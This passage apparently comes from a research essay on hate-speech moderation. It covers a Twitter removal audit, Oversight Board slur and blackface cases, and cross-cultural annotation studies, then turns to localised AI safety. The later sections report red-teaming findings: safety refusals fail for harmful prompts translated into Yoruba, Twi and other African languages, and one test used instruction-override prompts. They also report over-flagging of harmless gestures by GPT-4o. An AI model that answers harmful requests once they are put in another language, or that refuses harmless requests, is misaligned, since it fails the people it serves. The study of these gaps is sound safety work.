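These cases became known because something went badly wrong, so they cannot show how common such failures are. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) instead drew a random sample of 540,000 tweets from all 375 million public tweets posted in one 24-hour period in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter. The sample had 45,000 tweets for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where most tweets are in English. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet using Twitter's own definition of hate speech. Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online.

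The removal rates come from the random part of the sample, which had 30,000 tweets per language. Of the 706 hateful tweets in it, 144 (20.4%) were gone. This overstates how many Twitter removed, because some users had deleted their own tweets. Only 8.6% were gone because Twitter had suspended the account.

The last column below comes from a simulation of what Twitter's reported staff could have achieved.

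| Language | Hateful tweets | Gone after five months | Gone through suspension | Simulated reduction in exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58 | 26% | 12% | Substantial |
| Indonesian | 37 | 24% | 16% | Staffing not reported |
| Turkish | 151 | 23% | 5% | Staffing not reported |
| Arabic | 76 | 22% | 13% | Almost none |
| French | 181 | 20% | 9% | Substantial |
| Spanish | 97 | 18% | 6% | Almost none |
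| German | 74 | 16% | 9% | Substantial |
| Portuguese | 32 | 9% | 3% | Almost none |

Twitter could remove other kinds of content. About half of the adult content and 56% of the scams were gone. Among similar tweets and accounts, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to be removed and adult content was 17 points more likely, while hateful content was almost no more likely. Explicit calls for violence were removed no more often than other hate (12 of 60). Tonneau and colleagues conclude that most of the removals had little to do with hatefulness.

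The researchers also tested whether the effect of hatefulness on removal differed between languages, and found no detectable difference (p = 0.15). Because there were so few hateful tweets per language, the test could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 18 to 26 percentage points, so smaller inequalities may well exist. A version with extra controls, run on a third of the data, found some variation (p = 0.03). A test of account suspensions also found variation, although no single language stood out after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

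The raw percentages can mislead too. Much of Twitter's enforcement in Arabic was probably aimed at spam, so the 22% of hateful Arabic tweets that were gone may overstate how well it moderated hate. Twitter had suspended 27% of all the accounts in the Arabic sample, but only 12% of those that had posted hate.

### What reviewers could have done

In the simulation, a classifier ranks tweets by how hateful they seem and how much attention they attract, and human reviewers work down from the top. The share of a language's tweets that they can check in a day is

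$$p = \frac{M \, r \, h}{k \, V}$$

where M is the number of reviewers, r the number of tweets each reviews per hour, h the hours worked per day, k the number of reviewers who look at each tweet, and V the number of tweets posted per day. Tonneau and colleagues set r at 100, h at 8 and k at 3, so each reviewer accounts for about 267 tweets a day.

The classifiers were too inaccurate to remove tweets on their own, but about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of their rankings. In a language with 10 million tweets a day, that 3.2% is 320,000 tweets, which would take 1,200 reviewers to check. A team of 100 could check less than 0.3% of the day's tweets.

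In a simulation with the staff that Twitter reported in 2023, reviewers prevented on average 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets, a stand-in for exposure. Tweets in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained effectively unmoderated. Reaching a high level of protection took roughly 1,000 reviewers for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic, partly because there were about nine times as many Arabic tweets and partly because the classifier was worse in Arabic. Preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would have cost about 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue.

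*NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), one of two earlier studies of the classifiers, tested models on a random sample of about 30,000 Nigerian tweets, of which annotators had labelled 0.16% hateful. It scored the models by average precision, which is 100% if a model ranks every hateful tweet above all the others. A model trained on American posts scored 84% on similar American posts but 0.6% on the Nigerian sample. The best model trained on Nigerian tweets scored 34%, and even with that model, people would have had to review about 10,000 flagged tweets a day to catch 60% of the hateful ones.

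HATEDAY, an earlier study by Tonneau and colleagues that used tweets from the same day as the audit, found an average precision of 23% for five European languages and 9% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. But English scored only 10%, about the same as Arabic, and the best model for Nigeria scored 31%, compared with 12% for the best model for the United States. The Nigerian result depends on how hate is defined. Under the later audit's narrower definition, the best scores were 5% for Nigeria and 7% for the United States.

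### Do failures concentrate in neglected languages?

The simulation supports the claim that moderation fails in the places that need the rule, but Twitter's actual removals give it little support. The two results are compatible. Reviewers who worked down a well-ordered list would protect English speakers much better than Arabic speakers, but Twitter's removals hardly depended on whether a tweet was hateful. English speakers therefore got little benefit from their larger moderation staff, and about three-quarters of the hateful English tweets stayed up.

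The study does not show whether the result holds in the languages that companies have neglected most. Tonneau and colleagues chose only widely used languages that already had a public hate-speech dataset, which ruled out many smaller ones. Their sample did not include Burmese, Amharic, Tigrinya or Hebrew.

The audit shows that the location of the misses can have little to do with moderation. French accounted for an eighth of the random sample but 26% of the hateful tweets that stayed up. If French speakers did not want the rule, this would count as overlap under the definition used here, but the share of hateful tweets removed in French was close to the average. French had more misses because more of its tweets were hateful, and the same is true of Turkish. Each language's share of the misses is within one percentage point of its share of the hateful tweets.

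### Four causes, and whether they follow the norm

The cases suggest four main causes of failure, and none of them is strongly tied to the absence of a norm.

String matching does not depend on local norms. The Burmese word for chair would contain the characters of a racist slur however strongly people in Myanmar opposed racism, and because Burmese writers do not normally put spaces between words, it is harder to match only whole words. Software can also miss real abuse. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha 2025), which draws on interviews with 22 experts on moderation in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, describes a Tamil word for nipples that is common in sexual harassment. Software that strips words down to their stems turns it into the word for "sprout" and misses the harassment. People who know the language would probably catch such mistakes early, so they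 are more likely where the designers are foreign, but having foreign designers does not show that the local population lacks the norm.

The experts attributed the lack of reviewers and data to obstacles facing people who wanted to do the work. A lack of interest in the rule could in principle have the same effect, since people who care about hate speech are more likely to collect examples of it. But the experts said that companies had closed off access to users' posts, and that some researchers had stopped studying online harm in their regions because they could not get data. A linguist working on Quechua said that Google had invited their group to help without pay. In Myanmar, too, civil-society groups were already reporting posts, and several told BSR that they lacked the resources to keep doing Facebook's job for it.

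If anything, coded and new words suggest that a norm exists or is being enforced, because people have little reason to disguise an attack where nobody will object to it or remove it. In Kenya, according to an expert quoted by Shahid and colleagues, people spread hatred during the 2007–08 election with "madoadoa" (spots), and by 2022 had switched to the title of a popular song meaning "I am not told what to do". A word list from the first election would have missed the second slogan. But people may be hiding their meaning from a foreign company or the police, so the disguise doesn't prove that their neighbours disapprove.

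Money is the most plausible link between a place's norms and its moderation, because companies spend where they earn revenue or face regulators, and voters who want a rule may press for a law. A former Meta employee told Shahid and colleagues that the safety team put the United States first because most of the revenue came from Western markets. But revenue reflects how much advertisers will pay to reach people, not how much those people want protection. A law may not change much either. At the time of the Twitter audit, Germany required platforms to remove illegal hate speech, yet hateful German tweets were no more likely to disappear than those in languages not covered by such a law. Tonneau and colleagues suggest this may be because regulators had fined companies for poor reporting and procedures rather than for failing to remove posts.

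### Does silence mean that people do not want the rule?

A company could reply that it spends little on moderating a language because few of its speakers complain, and that few complain because few mind what moderation misses. If this were right, many of these misses would do little harm, and spending more on those languages would be a waste.

The reply fails for Myanmar and Ethiopia because people there did complain, for years in Myanmar and by name in Ethiopia. A low number of reports from Myanmar would not have proved much either. According to BSR, many users had come online so recently that they did not know how to set up an email account, and members of vulnerable groups were censoring themselves. Both would make people who objected to a post less likely to report it.

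The reply is untested for the languages in the Twitter audit, because the researchers measured neither complaints nor demand. For the worst tweets, the reply is hard to believe. Twitter left up open calls to kill members of ethnic and religious groups, and a norm against such threats exists nearly everywhere. It also left up most hate in English, where nobody would take the failure as a sign that English speakers are indifferent to hate.

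The reply is more plausible for a ban on one word. Many people in Myanmar used "kalar" daily and saw nothing wrong with it, and a company that had asked them first would have learned this. The reply might even be right about most of the population and a wider rule. Suppose only Muslims, about 5% of the country, wanted a rule against anti-Muslim incitement, so that d in the earlier formula is 0.05. A filter that removes one innocent post for every attack is worth using if a missed attack is more than 20 times as bad as a wrongful removal. BSR judged that missed incitement put lives at risk, whereas wrongful removals were less severe and Facebook could often restore the posts, so a factor of 20 is easy to defend. If the filter removes ten innocent posts for every attack, as a search for the characters of "kalar" might, the factor has to exceed 200, and a company would do better to keep the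 rule and replace the filter.

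## Who decides that a rule is not wanted?

The figure of 0.05 for Myanmar gives every resident an equal say over a rule that protects one resident in twenty. To make that choice visible, suppose a place contains several groups, and each group g wants the rule to a degree d. Demand in the place as a whole is then

$$d_p = \sum_g w_g \, d_g$$

where the weights w add up to 1. If the weights are population shares, d is 0.05. If all the weight goes to Muslims, d is 1. A filter that removes ten innocent posts for every attack is then worth using when a missed attack is more than 10 times as bad as a wrongful removal, instead of more than 200 times. A survey can estimate how much each group wants the rule, but it can't say how much each group should count.

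### A Dutch tradition in blackface

On 5 December 2020, a Facebook user in the Netherlands posted a 17-second video of a child meeting Sinterklaas, the Dutch Saint Nicholas, and two of his helpers, each called Zwarte Piet, or Black Pete. The helpers were white adults with blackened faces and Afro wigs. Another user in the country reported the video, and Facebook removed it the next day under a four-month-old rule against caricatures of Black people in blackface. The rule uses blackface as a proxy for a racist attack. According to the Oversight Board's *Depiction of Zwarte Piet*, it treats any use of blackface as such an attack, whatever the user intended, unless the post condemns the practice or raises awareness of it.

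The user said the post was meant for the child and that "the color does not matter". The Oversight Board accepted that many Dutch people enjoy the tradition without apparent racist intent, and that posting about it could count as taking part in cultural life, which human rights law protects. The video had fewer than 1,000 views and fewer than 50 reactions, and since these were mostly likes and loves, hardly anyone in its audience seems to have wanted it removed.

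Many Black people in the Netherlands saw the figure differently. A United Nations committee on racial discrimination had found that many people of African descent experience Zwarte Piet as a vestige of slavery. The Dutch Ombudsman for Children had concluded that the portrayals can contribute to bullying, exclusion and discrimination. Some Black children reportedly felt unsafe at home during the festival and were afraid to go to school. People who protested peacefully against Zwarte Piet had faced intimidation and violence, so a lack of complaints from Black users would have been weak evidence that they didn't mind.

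In 2021 a majority of the Oversight Board upheld the removal. The majority thought that the accumulation of such images creates a degrading environment for Black people, and noted that families could still share versions of the tradition without blackface. The dissenting members saw too little evidence that this video would cause that harm. They also thought a rule against cumulative harm was hard to distinguish from a rule against giving offence, and worried that Facebook might distort or even replace a debate the Dutch were already having.

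It isn't clear how much of that debate reached the company. Facebook had consulted more than 60 outside experts and groups about harmful stereotypes, but the dissenters wanted to know how many came from countries that celebrate Sinterklaas. Of the 22 public comments on the case, 15 came from the United States and Canada and only seven from Europe.

Everyone agreed about what the video showed, so better detection would not have helped. Whether Facebook enforced the rule where its norm was absent depends on whose wishes count. It did if we go by the people who celebrate the festival, but not if we go by Black Dutch people, who had good reason to want the rule.

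### A Polish word that some speakers call neutral

In Poland, the disputed error was a failure to remove a post. Before the European elections of June 2024, the far-right alliance Confederation posted a meme in which a Black man walks up behind the prime minister, Donald Tusk. The text reads: "I've brought the murzyn from the immigration pact." Ten users reported the post, which had about 170,000 views, but Meta left it up.

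Meta kept "murzyn" off the Polish slur list partly because it worried about similar-looking words and partly because it considered the word's past use neutral, though it accepted that people can use it with contempt. Some Polish speakers still regard it as neutral. Experts told the Oversight Board that many people considered it neutral in the twentieth century, but that it had negative connotations before then and had once meant a slave. It also appears in proverbs that imply Black people are inferior or unclean. In 2020 the Polish Language Council advised against using it in public, and the main dictionaries now mark it as offensive.

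Black-led groups in Poland had done much to bring about this change. In April 2025, a majority of the Board ruled that Meta should remove the post and add the word to its list of slurs. The majority found it "especially compelling" that the people the word refers to consider it derogatory and harmful. The dissenters replied that an offensive word is not necessarily a slur under Meta's definition. They wanted evidence that the word's use had been, and still was, intrinsic to discrimination and violence. They also thought voters should be able to see what a party says during a campaign. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised the ruling as an ad hoc addition to the list, since Meta already has a process in which regional teams decide what counts as a slur.

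Meta then ran the word through that process and chose something in between. In its report for the second half of 2025, Meta classed "murzyn" as a "proxy term", a word that people often use to stand for a protected group. An attack on "murzyns" now counts as an attack on Black people, but the word alone breaks no rule. The change protects speakers who use the word neutrally. It may do little about posts like the one in the case, because the Board had said Meta's rules would have allowed the meme without the slur.

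The choice of whose wishes count matters more for a miss than for a false flag, because d multiplies only the misses in the loss formula. Leaving the meme up caused no loss if only the speakers who find the word neutral count, but a loss close to the maximum if Black people in Poland count most. In that case, the meme's 170,000 views make the loss larger.

### Slurs that members of the group use themselves

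People may want a general rule against a word but not want the rule applied to their own use of it. In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture posted pictures, each showing a word that people use against effeminate men, such as "zamel". The caption explained that the user had been abused with one of the words, did not encourage their use, and wanted "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms".

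According to the Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), five moderators reviewed the post in turn:

1. The first, who handled a report of nudity, took no action.
2. The second, who handled a report of sexual solicitation, removed the post as hate speech.
3. The third restored it after the user appealed.
4. The fourth removed it again after someone reported it as hate speech.
5. The fifth rejected the user's second appeal.

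All five were fluent in Arabic. Meta's rules already allowed people to use slurs in an empowering way or to discuss them, and the user had stated that purpose. Meta restored the post only because an employee happened to notice the removal and filled in an internal form. The Oversight Board pointed out that staff are much less likely to notice such mistakes in other languages or in posts by groups with few members at Meta.

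The user also said that homophobic trolls often reported the account in large numbers, so the number of reports was a poor measure of what the target group wanted.

The Board recommended translating the moderators' internal guidance into Modern Standard Arabic. Meta declined because all its reviewers read English and translations of frequently changing rules could lag behind or introduce errors (*Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures*, 2022).

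Similar removals continued. In April 2026, according to Meta's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026), the company admitted wrongly removing a Brazilian post that used a reclaimed slur and was about the love stories of older lesbian women. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), published that June, covers five more removed posts. Meta restored all five once the Board asked about them.

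| Post | Whom the word usually insults | Why Meta restored the post |
|---|---|---|
| A podcast clip from Greece with a transgender drag queen | Gay men | The guest used the word about themselves |
| A video in Turkish, filmed in Berlin ("ibne") | Gay men | The user applied the word to themselves |
| A comment to a friend in Ecuador ("cholo") | Poorer Indigenous and mestizo people | Ecuadorians often use the word with affection |
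| A rap battle in the United States (the N-word and "cracker") | Black people and white people | The rappers used the words self-referentially |
| A Hindi video about Udaiya Chamar, a 19th-century revolutionary | Dalits, whom the caste system long marginalised | The video raised awareness of Dalit history |

Meta had different kinds of reasons. For the Greek and Turkish posts and the rap battle, it mattered who was speaking and about whom. For the Hindi video, the purpose mattered. "Chamar" was also part of the hero's name, so nobody could have told his story without it. Only the reason for restoring the Ecuadorian comment concerns how people in a particular country use a word.

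### Why a list drawn by country cannot settle these cases

A slur list can only include or omit a word in each market, but people in the same country, speaking the same language, can use that word either to reclaim it or to attack. Suppose that 1,000 posts in one market contain a word, 400 of them friendly uses by members of the group and 600 attacks on it. If the platform lists the word and removes every match, it wrongly flags the 400 friendly posts. If it doesn't list the word, it misses the 600 attacks.

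Smaller markets reduce these errors only if the friendly and hostile speakers live in different ones. The Turkish speaker in Berlin shows why they often don't. This user joked about shocking "the Turks in Berlin", which suggests that people nearby felt differently about the word "ibne". A list for Germany would leave out Turkish, and one for Türkiye would not cover Berlin. Even a list for Turkish speakers in Berlin would apply to both the user and anyone there who used the word as an insult.

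Drawing regional lines more finely can still remove some errors. After the Oversight Board took up the Arabic case, Meta dropped "zamel" from its general Arabic list but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa. If the word is an insult mainly there, false flags should fall elsewhere, though the change doesn't help gay men in the Maghreb who reclaim the word.

To protect them, a platform needs information about the speaker or the purpose, which Meta's exceptions are meant to take into account. Meta requires users to make their intent clear and now lets them add context when they appeal. The added context helps after a wrongful removal but doesn't prevent one. It also doesn't settle disagreements among readers. Advocates for LGBTQ people told the Board that some audiences may go on hearing a word as a slur whatever the speaker means by it, so it is hard to declare any word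 fully reclaimed. The wishes of a gay reader who finds "zamel" painful conflict with those of the gay writer.

### How much do countries disagree?

If people within each country largely agreed, it would matter less whom a platform asked. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) tested how much hate speech judgements differ between Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. They built CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts. They took 980 from an existing collection that mainly reflects North America, and gathered 150 from each of the other four countries by searching for group names and hateful words that local people had suggested.

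Five people from each country then labelled every post as hate or not hate, using the same definition, and the majority label became that country's label. All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

These figures are weaker evidence of national norms than they look, because most of the disagreement would remain if every panel were international. Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five labels for each post, ignoring nationality. These mixed panels disagreed on about 19% of posts, compared with about 21% when each panel came from a single country. The difference is too large to be an accident, and it rises to seven points for Singapore and South Africa.

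Agreement within countries was only moderate, ranging from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A national label therefore often reflects a narrow majority among five people.

Such a majority can easily include no one from the target group. One post complained that Malays, a minority in Singapore, had a "holier than thou" attitude. The Australian and British panels labelled it hate, but the Singaporean panel did not. Perhaps Singaporeans understood the remark better, or perhaps few of the five annotators were Malay. If a minority makes up 15% of a country's annotators, a random panel of five will include none of its members 44% of the time, and they will be the majority on fewer than 3% of panels. Lee and colleagues recommend studying differences between ethnic groups within a country, and name Singapore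 as an example.

In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) ran a similar experiment with memes. They translated the captions of 300 English memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and had at least five native speakers in each of five countries judge every meme in their own language.

| | CREHate | Multi3Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 1,580 English posts | 300 memes, each in five languages |
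| Countries | Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa, United States | China, Germany, India, Mexico, United States |
| All five countries agree | 56.2% | 44% |
| Average agreement of two countries | 78.8% | 74% |
| Agreement of random mixed panels | 81% | 79% |
| Lowest pair | 74.0% (Singapore and South Africa) | 67% (India and United States) |

National differences were larger for the memes, as one would expect from countries that don't share a language. The American panels called 51% of the memes hateful and the Chinese panels 63%. One meme joked about being just in time for New Year in Cologne, and only the German panel considered it hate speech. A wave of sexual assaults took place in the city on New Year's Eve 2015, followed by a bitter argument about refugees.

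Disagreement also depended on the target. On average, two countries agreed on about 78% of the memes about religion but only 61% of those about LGBTQ people. China and the United States agreed on just 42% of the LGBTQ memes and gave opposite labels to the rest. These memes were all about transgender people and used only three pictures, so the exact figure may not hold for other memes. Bui and colleagues also asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain why the two countries differed. About 85% of the explanations concerned culture, such as social norms or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries, and about 5% concerned language errors.

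Both studies asked whether something is hate speech, which isn't the same as asking whether a platform should remove it. Someone can call a meme hateful and want it left up.

### Laws and surveys as evidence of demand

A company that wants to know whether a country wants a rule could look up its laws. Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024), in *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 493 definitions of hate speech, 116 of them from legislation. Sexual orientation was among the five most common elements in the definitions from research papers, dictionaries and Wikipedia, but not in those from laws. They found that Syria's legislation is narrowly about race, Jordan's emphasises physical action and terrorism, and Israel's is the most detailed of the three, but none covers sexual orientation or gender. A platform that used these laws to measure demand would not protect gay people there from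 hate speech about their sexual orientation, even if all of them wanted it to.

A country may also lack a law against something its people object to. In the Dutch case, the Oversight Board noted that international human rights law would let a state ban blackface only in extreme circumstances, such as incitement. So the absence of a ban doesn't show that a country's people are indifferent to blackface.

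Surveys are a more direct way to find out whether people want a rule. In October and November 2024, the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2025) and the University of Oxford surveyed about 13,500 people in Australia, Brazil, Britain, France, Germany, Greece, Slovakia, South Africa, Sweden and the United States. They asked whether platforms should remove certain kinds of content and whether users should be allowed to post them. *Oxford study reveals support for online content moderation over freedom of speech* (2025), in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, reports that about 79% of respondents wanted incitement to violence removed, compared with 63% in the United States. Only 17% thought that users should be allowed to post discriminatory content that attacks groups of people.

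Demand for these broad rules is therefore high even in a country with an unusually strong tradition of free speech. People agree less about who should be in charge. heise online's *Social media* reports that the ten countries had no clear common view on who is responsible for a balanced online environment, and that answers to some questions varied greatly between them. In 2024 the Reuters Institute, a centre for research on journalism, asked people in eight countries who should be responsible for content policies online. It reported the results in *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content*. This preference is some evidence against letting the state speak for its citizens on this subject.

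National percentages reveal very little about the views of small target groups. If a minority makes up 5% of a country, 79% national support for a rule could mean that all of the minority and 78% of everyone else want it, or that none of the minority and 83% of everyone else do. The ten-country survey averaged about 1,350 respondents per country, so a group of that size would supply about 68 of them, and its percentage would have a margin of error of around 12 points either way. To learn what the group thinks, researchers have to deliberately recruit more of its members.

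The questions are also much broader than the disputes. A Dutch parent could oppose discriminatory attacks on groups without regarding Zwarte Piet as one. The dispute over "murzyn" was likewise about whether the word is an attack, and people's answers about attacks in general can't settle that.

### Local majorities, target groups or human rights?

Those who would defer to local majorities can argue that the people who live under a rule should make it, and that no Dutch or Polish voter can remove Meta's policy staff. Majorities also change their minds. A growing number of Dutch organisations had already adopted versions of Piet without blackface, and the dissenters in that case feared that a company's ban could disrupt the kind of democratic process that reduces discrimination. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) adds a practical reason, based on workshops with 33 people who work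 on moderation in companies and civil society. It found that trying to write rules for the whole world produces vague and Western-centric policies.

The Arabic account is the hardest case for this view. Some Arabic speakers live in countries that punish LGBTQ people for expressing themselves, where a majority might well vote to remove the account and leave up the slurs it was trying to reclaim. Deferring to majorities except on rules that protect minorities would leave out most hate-speech rules.

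Giving priority to the target group avoids this result. A miss harms the group far more than it harms anyone else, and a group that makes up 5% of the population will lose every vote in which the rest are indifferent. Its members also tend to know more about how people use the word against them. The majority took this approach to "murzyn", and it fits Lepore and Stone's advice to distrust one's own intuitions about slurs aimed at others.

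But members of the same group can disagree, so a platform that gives priority to gay Arabic speakers must still choose between the writer who wants to reclaim "zamel" and the reader who never wants to see it again. A sensible compromise is to let the group decide whether a word is a slur and let its members use it about themselves, which is roughly Meta's written policy. It is also unclear which groups should have priority. Meta treats "cracker" as a slur against white people, who are the majority in the United States. If the reason for priority is that small or dominated groups cannot protect themselves by voting, white Americans have a much weaker claim to it than Dalits, even though a rule about race covers both.

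A third position sets a minimum based on human rights. Local wishes can raise protection above this floor but never lower it:

$$d_p = \max(f, \; d_{\text{local}})$$

Here f is the floor. OpenAI follows a similar principle when it adapts its models to different countries but keeps some limits fixed. This approach is attractive because a minority's safety no longer depends on winning a local argument. Human rights law also protects speakers, since the Oversight Board agreed that sparing people offence is not by itself a legitimate reason to restrict speech. The Arabic account has a claim to both protections, as the speech of a persecuted group and as an attempt to weaken the words used against that group.

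Deciding where to put the floor is difficult, and careful readers of the same law disagreed widely about it in the Dutch and Polish cases. The Board agreed that the Zwarte Piet video would be protected against a state ban, but the majority held that a company may go further than a state if it explains why, because degrading images do harm as they accumulate. In the Polish case, the dissenters said the idea of cumulative harm was so elastic that it made the necessity test meaningless. They would have required incitement to likely and imminent violence, discrimination or hostility before a post was removed. If the floor is set at incitement, both posts stay up unless local people want them removed, and someone must again decide which local people count. The majority's floor would remove both posts whatever local people want. Open calls to kill members of a group fall below either floor, but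 most people in the surveys wanted incitement to violence removed anyway.

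## Do localised safety rules for AI models fit the places they are meant for?

Crossing your fingers is a way to wish someone luck in the United States, but in parts of Vietnam it can offend people, especially women. A company whose AI system draws pictures or gives travel advice in both countries can write a localised policy, meaning a safety policy whose rules or definitions change with the country, language or community. Or it can keep one worldwide rule, such as "do not help users insult people by accident", and improve the proxy so that the system recognises insults in each place. A better proxy is enough for crossed fingers, because travellers everywhere want to avoid insulting their hosts, but not for jokes about a president or questions about same-sex marriage, where people in different countries may want different rules.

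### Gestures that offend in only some countries

In *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI systems handle such differences. Their dataset, MC-SIGNS, covers 25 gestures and 85 countries, and records for 288 gesture-country pairs whether the gesture is offensive in that country. About five people from the country's region, though not always from the country itself, rated each pair. A pair counts as offensive if at least three raters called the gesture hateful, offensive or rude, or if even one called it hateful. Raters had to consider how other people, including minorities, might take the gesture, and not just whether they found it offensive themselves. This gives target groups more say than a majority vote would, since one rater in five who considers a gesture hateful towards Jews is enough for the pair to count as offensive.

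GPT-4o, which can read images, rated a picture of each gesture for the country in question, and Gemma 2B, a small text model, rated a description. Yerukola and colleagues asked the image generators DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3 to draw someone making the gesture in that country, and counted the refusals.

| System | Task | Offensive pairs caught | Harmless pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Rate a description | 99% | 1% |
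| GPT-4o | Rate a picture | 87% | 42% |
| Imagen 3 | Draw the gesture or refuse | 47.7% | 70% |
| DALL-E 3 | Draw the gesture or refuse | 10.7% | At least 93% |

Given 100 pairs of a gesture and a place where it offends, and 100 pairs where it is harmless, GPT-4o would miss 13 of the offensive pairs and wrongly flag 58 of the harmless ones, so 82% of its errors would be in places where the gesture is harmless. DALL-E 3 would miss 89 of the offensive pairs and wrongly refuse at most 7 of the harmless ones, so more than 90% of its errors would be in places where the gesture offends.

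GPT-4o flagged most gestures and DALL-E 3 drew nearly all of them, whatever the country. MC-SIGNS defines an offensive gesture by the local norm, so, as with obscenity, a system that flags everything can by definition be wrong only where the norm is absent. A system that flags nothing can make only the opposite error, which is to miss gestures where the norm is present. How much a system adjusts to the country has to be measured separately. For gestures that are harmless in the United States but offensive in some other country, GPT-4o flagged 87% in the other country and 70% in the United States.

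The task affected the errors too. Labelling a picture is different from refusing a request, so the rates for GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 are not strictly comparable. Another test used ten gestures that are friendly or neutral in the United States but offensive in other countries. GPT-4o saw a picture and had to say whether a user could make the gesture in one of those countries for its American purpose, such as wishing someone luck. It wrongly approved the gesture 83% of the time. GPT-4o therefore flagged too many gestures when asked about offence and too few when asked for friendly advice. The misses are the more serious errors here, because a traveller who follows the bad advice may insult his hosts, while one who avoids a harmless gesture loses almost nothing.

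Newer models have replaced both GPT-4o and DALL-E 3, so these rates may not hold for current systems.

### Local vocabulary and local rules

In 2024 Cohere For AI, a research lab, released the Aya red-teaming data, a collection of harmful prompts that people wrote in eight languages to test chatbots. Each prompt has a label, either "global" for a harm that people in most cultures would recognise or "local" for one that takes knowledge of a particular culture or its history to recognise.

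A harm can be local in this sense even if it breaks a rule that people hold almost everywhere. For example, "peaceful" is used in India as a slur for Muslims, and a guard model that already has a rule against slurs only needs to learn this usage to catch it. With a photograph of bare breasts, a company would still have to choose a rule, however much local knowledge it had.

### The same rules in other languages

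Most safety training uses English, and a rule that works in English may fail in another language even if its speakers want the rule just as much. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that government bodies from eight countries and the European Union ran together. The testers translated English prompts into nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Human annotators judged whether the replies of two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, were safe and relevant.

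On average, 85% of one model's replies were acceptable and 74% of the other's. Results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15% of those in English. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same category of prompts. Swahili speakers' norms cannot explain that gap, because they were the same for both models.

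These results are only indicative. The exercise had ended by June 2025, both models are now old, and for most languages only a few people judged the replies. The acceptability rate also does not separate false flags from misses.

One prompt did depend on a local rule. Canada's team translated some of the prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the replies by the law and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. A prompt about misusing copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so refusing on copyright grounds would be a false positive there. The same refusal would be correct in Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death. As with Meta's slur lists, the language of a prompt does not determine which rule applies.

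Refusals are an unreliable measure of safety in languages that a model handles badly. According to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101 refused a large share of harmful prompts in English but none in Yoruba. When the models did little measurable harm in Yoruba, it was often because they could not follow the request. Such a model could become more dangerous as its Yoruba improves, unless its refusals improve too. Gemini 2.0 Flash combined good comprehension with few harmful replies in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, so safety is possible in these languages.

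### Translated and rewritten prompts in four African languages

These failures could have a cultural cause, if models recognise a harmful request in its English form but not in the form it takes in Ghana or Ethiopia. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They machine-translated English requests that a model should refuse into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and had native speakers correct the translations. The speakers then rewrote each request as people in their community would put it, keeping its harmful purpose.

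The resulting dataset, LoDNA, mostly compares two versions of requests that came from English. Only a small extra set in Twi contains harms that local people thought of themselves. The dataset can show whether local phrasing matters, but not whether local people worry about harms that the English requests leave out.

Local phrasing hardly affected how likely the models were to refuse. Across four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average calculated probability of a standard refusal was 1.05% for the translations and 1.15% for the rewritten versions. If culture were the main obstacle, the models should have refused the plain translations far more often.

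Oppong and colleagues also examined the models' internal states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads. They averaged these numbers over harmful English prompts and subtracted the average over safe English prompts. The difference, $r_{\text{en}}$, is a direction that separates harmful English prompts from safe ones. The same calculation in another language gives $r_{\ell}$. The share of the English signal that survives in the other language is

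$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A share of 100% means that a harmful purpose moves the model's state as far along the English direction in the other language as in English, and a share of zero means that it doesn't move the state along that direction at all in the other language.

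For the translated prompts, the share was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six. The exception was Llama in Swahili, which retained 27% for the translations and 28% for the rewritten versions. In each language, the two versions produced almost the same direction. So the models represented them as similar requests, but neither triggered much of the signal that goes with refusal in English.

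The low refusal rates may have other causes. Models of this size have had no explicit safety training in African languages, and they often repeated themselves, switched languages or wrote nonsense, which would make a standard refusal less likely whatever the request. But Mistral answered at least one harmful request in fluent Swahili, so poor language skills do not explain every failure.

The researchers did not ask people in the four communities which requests a model should refuse, and they did not measure false flags. Still, an absent norm is unlikely to have caused the misses. The models might well have refused the same requests in English. A model that has never learned to refuse requests in Twi is as likely to miss a request for help with a murder as a breach of local etiquette.

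### Training a guard model on local data

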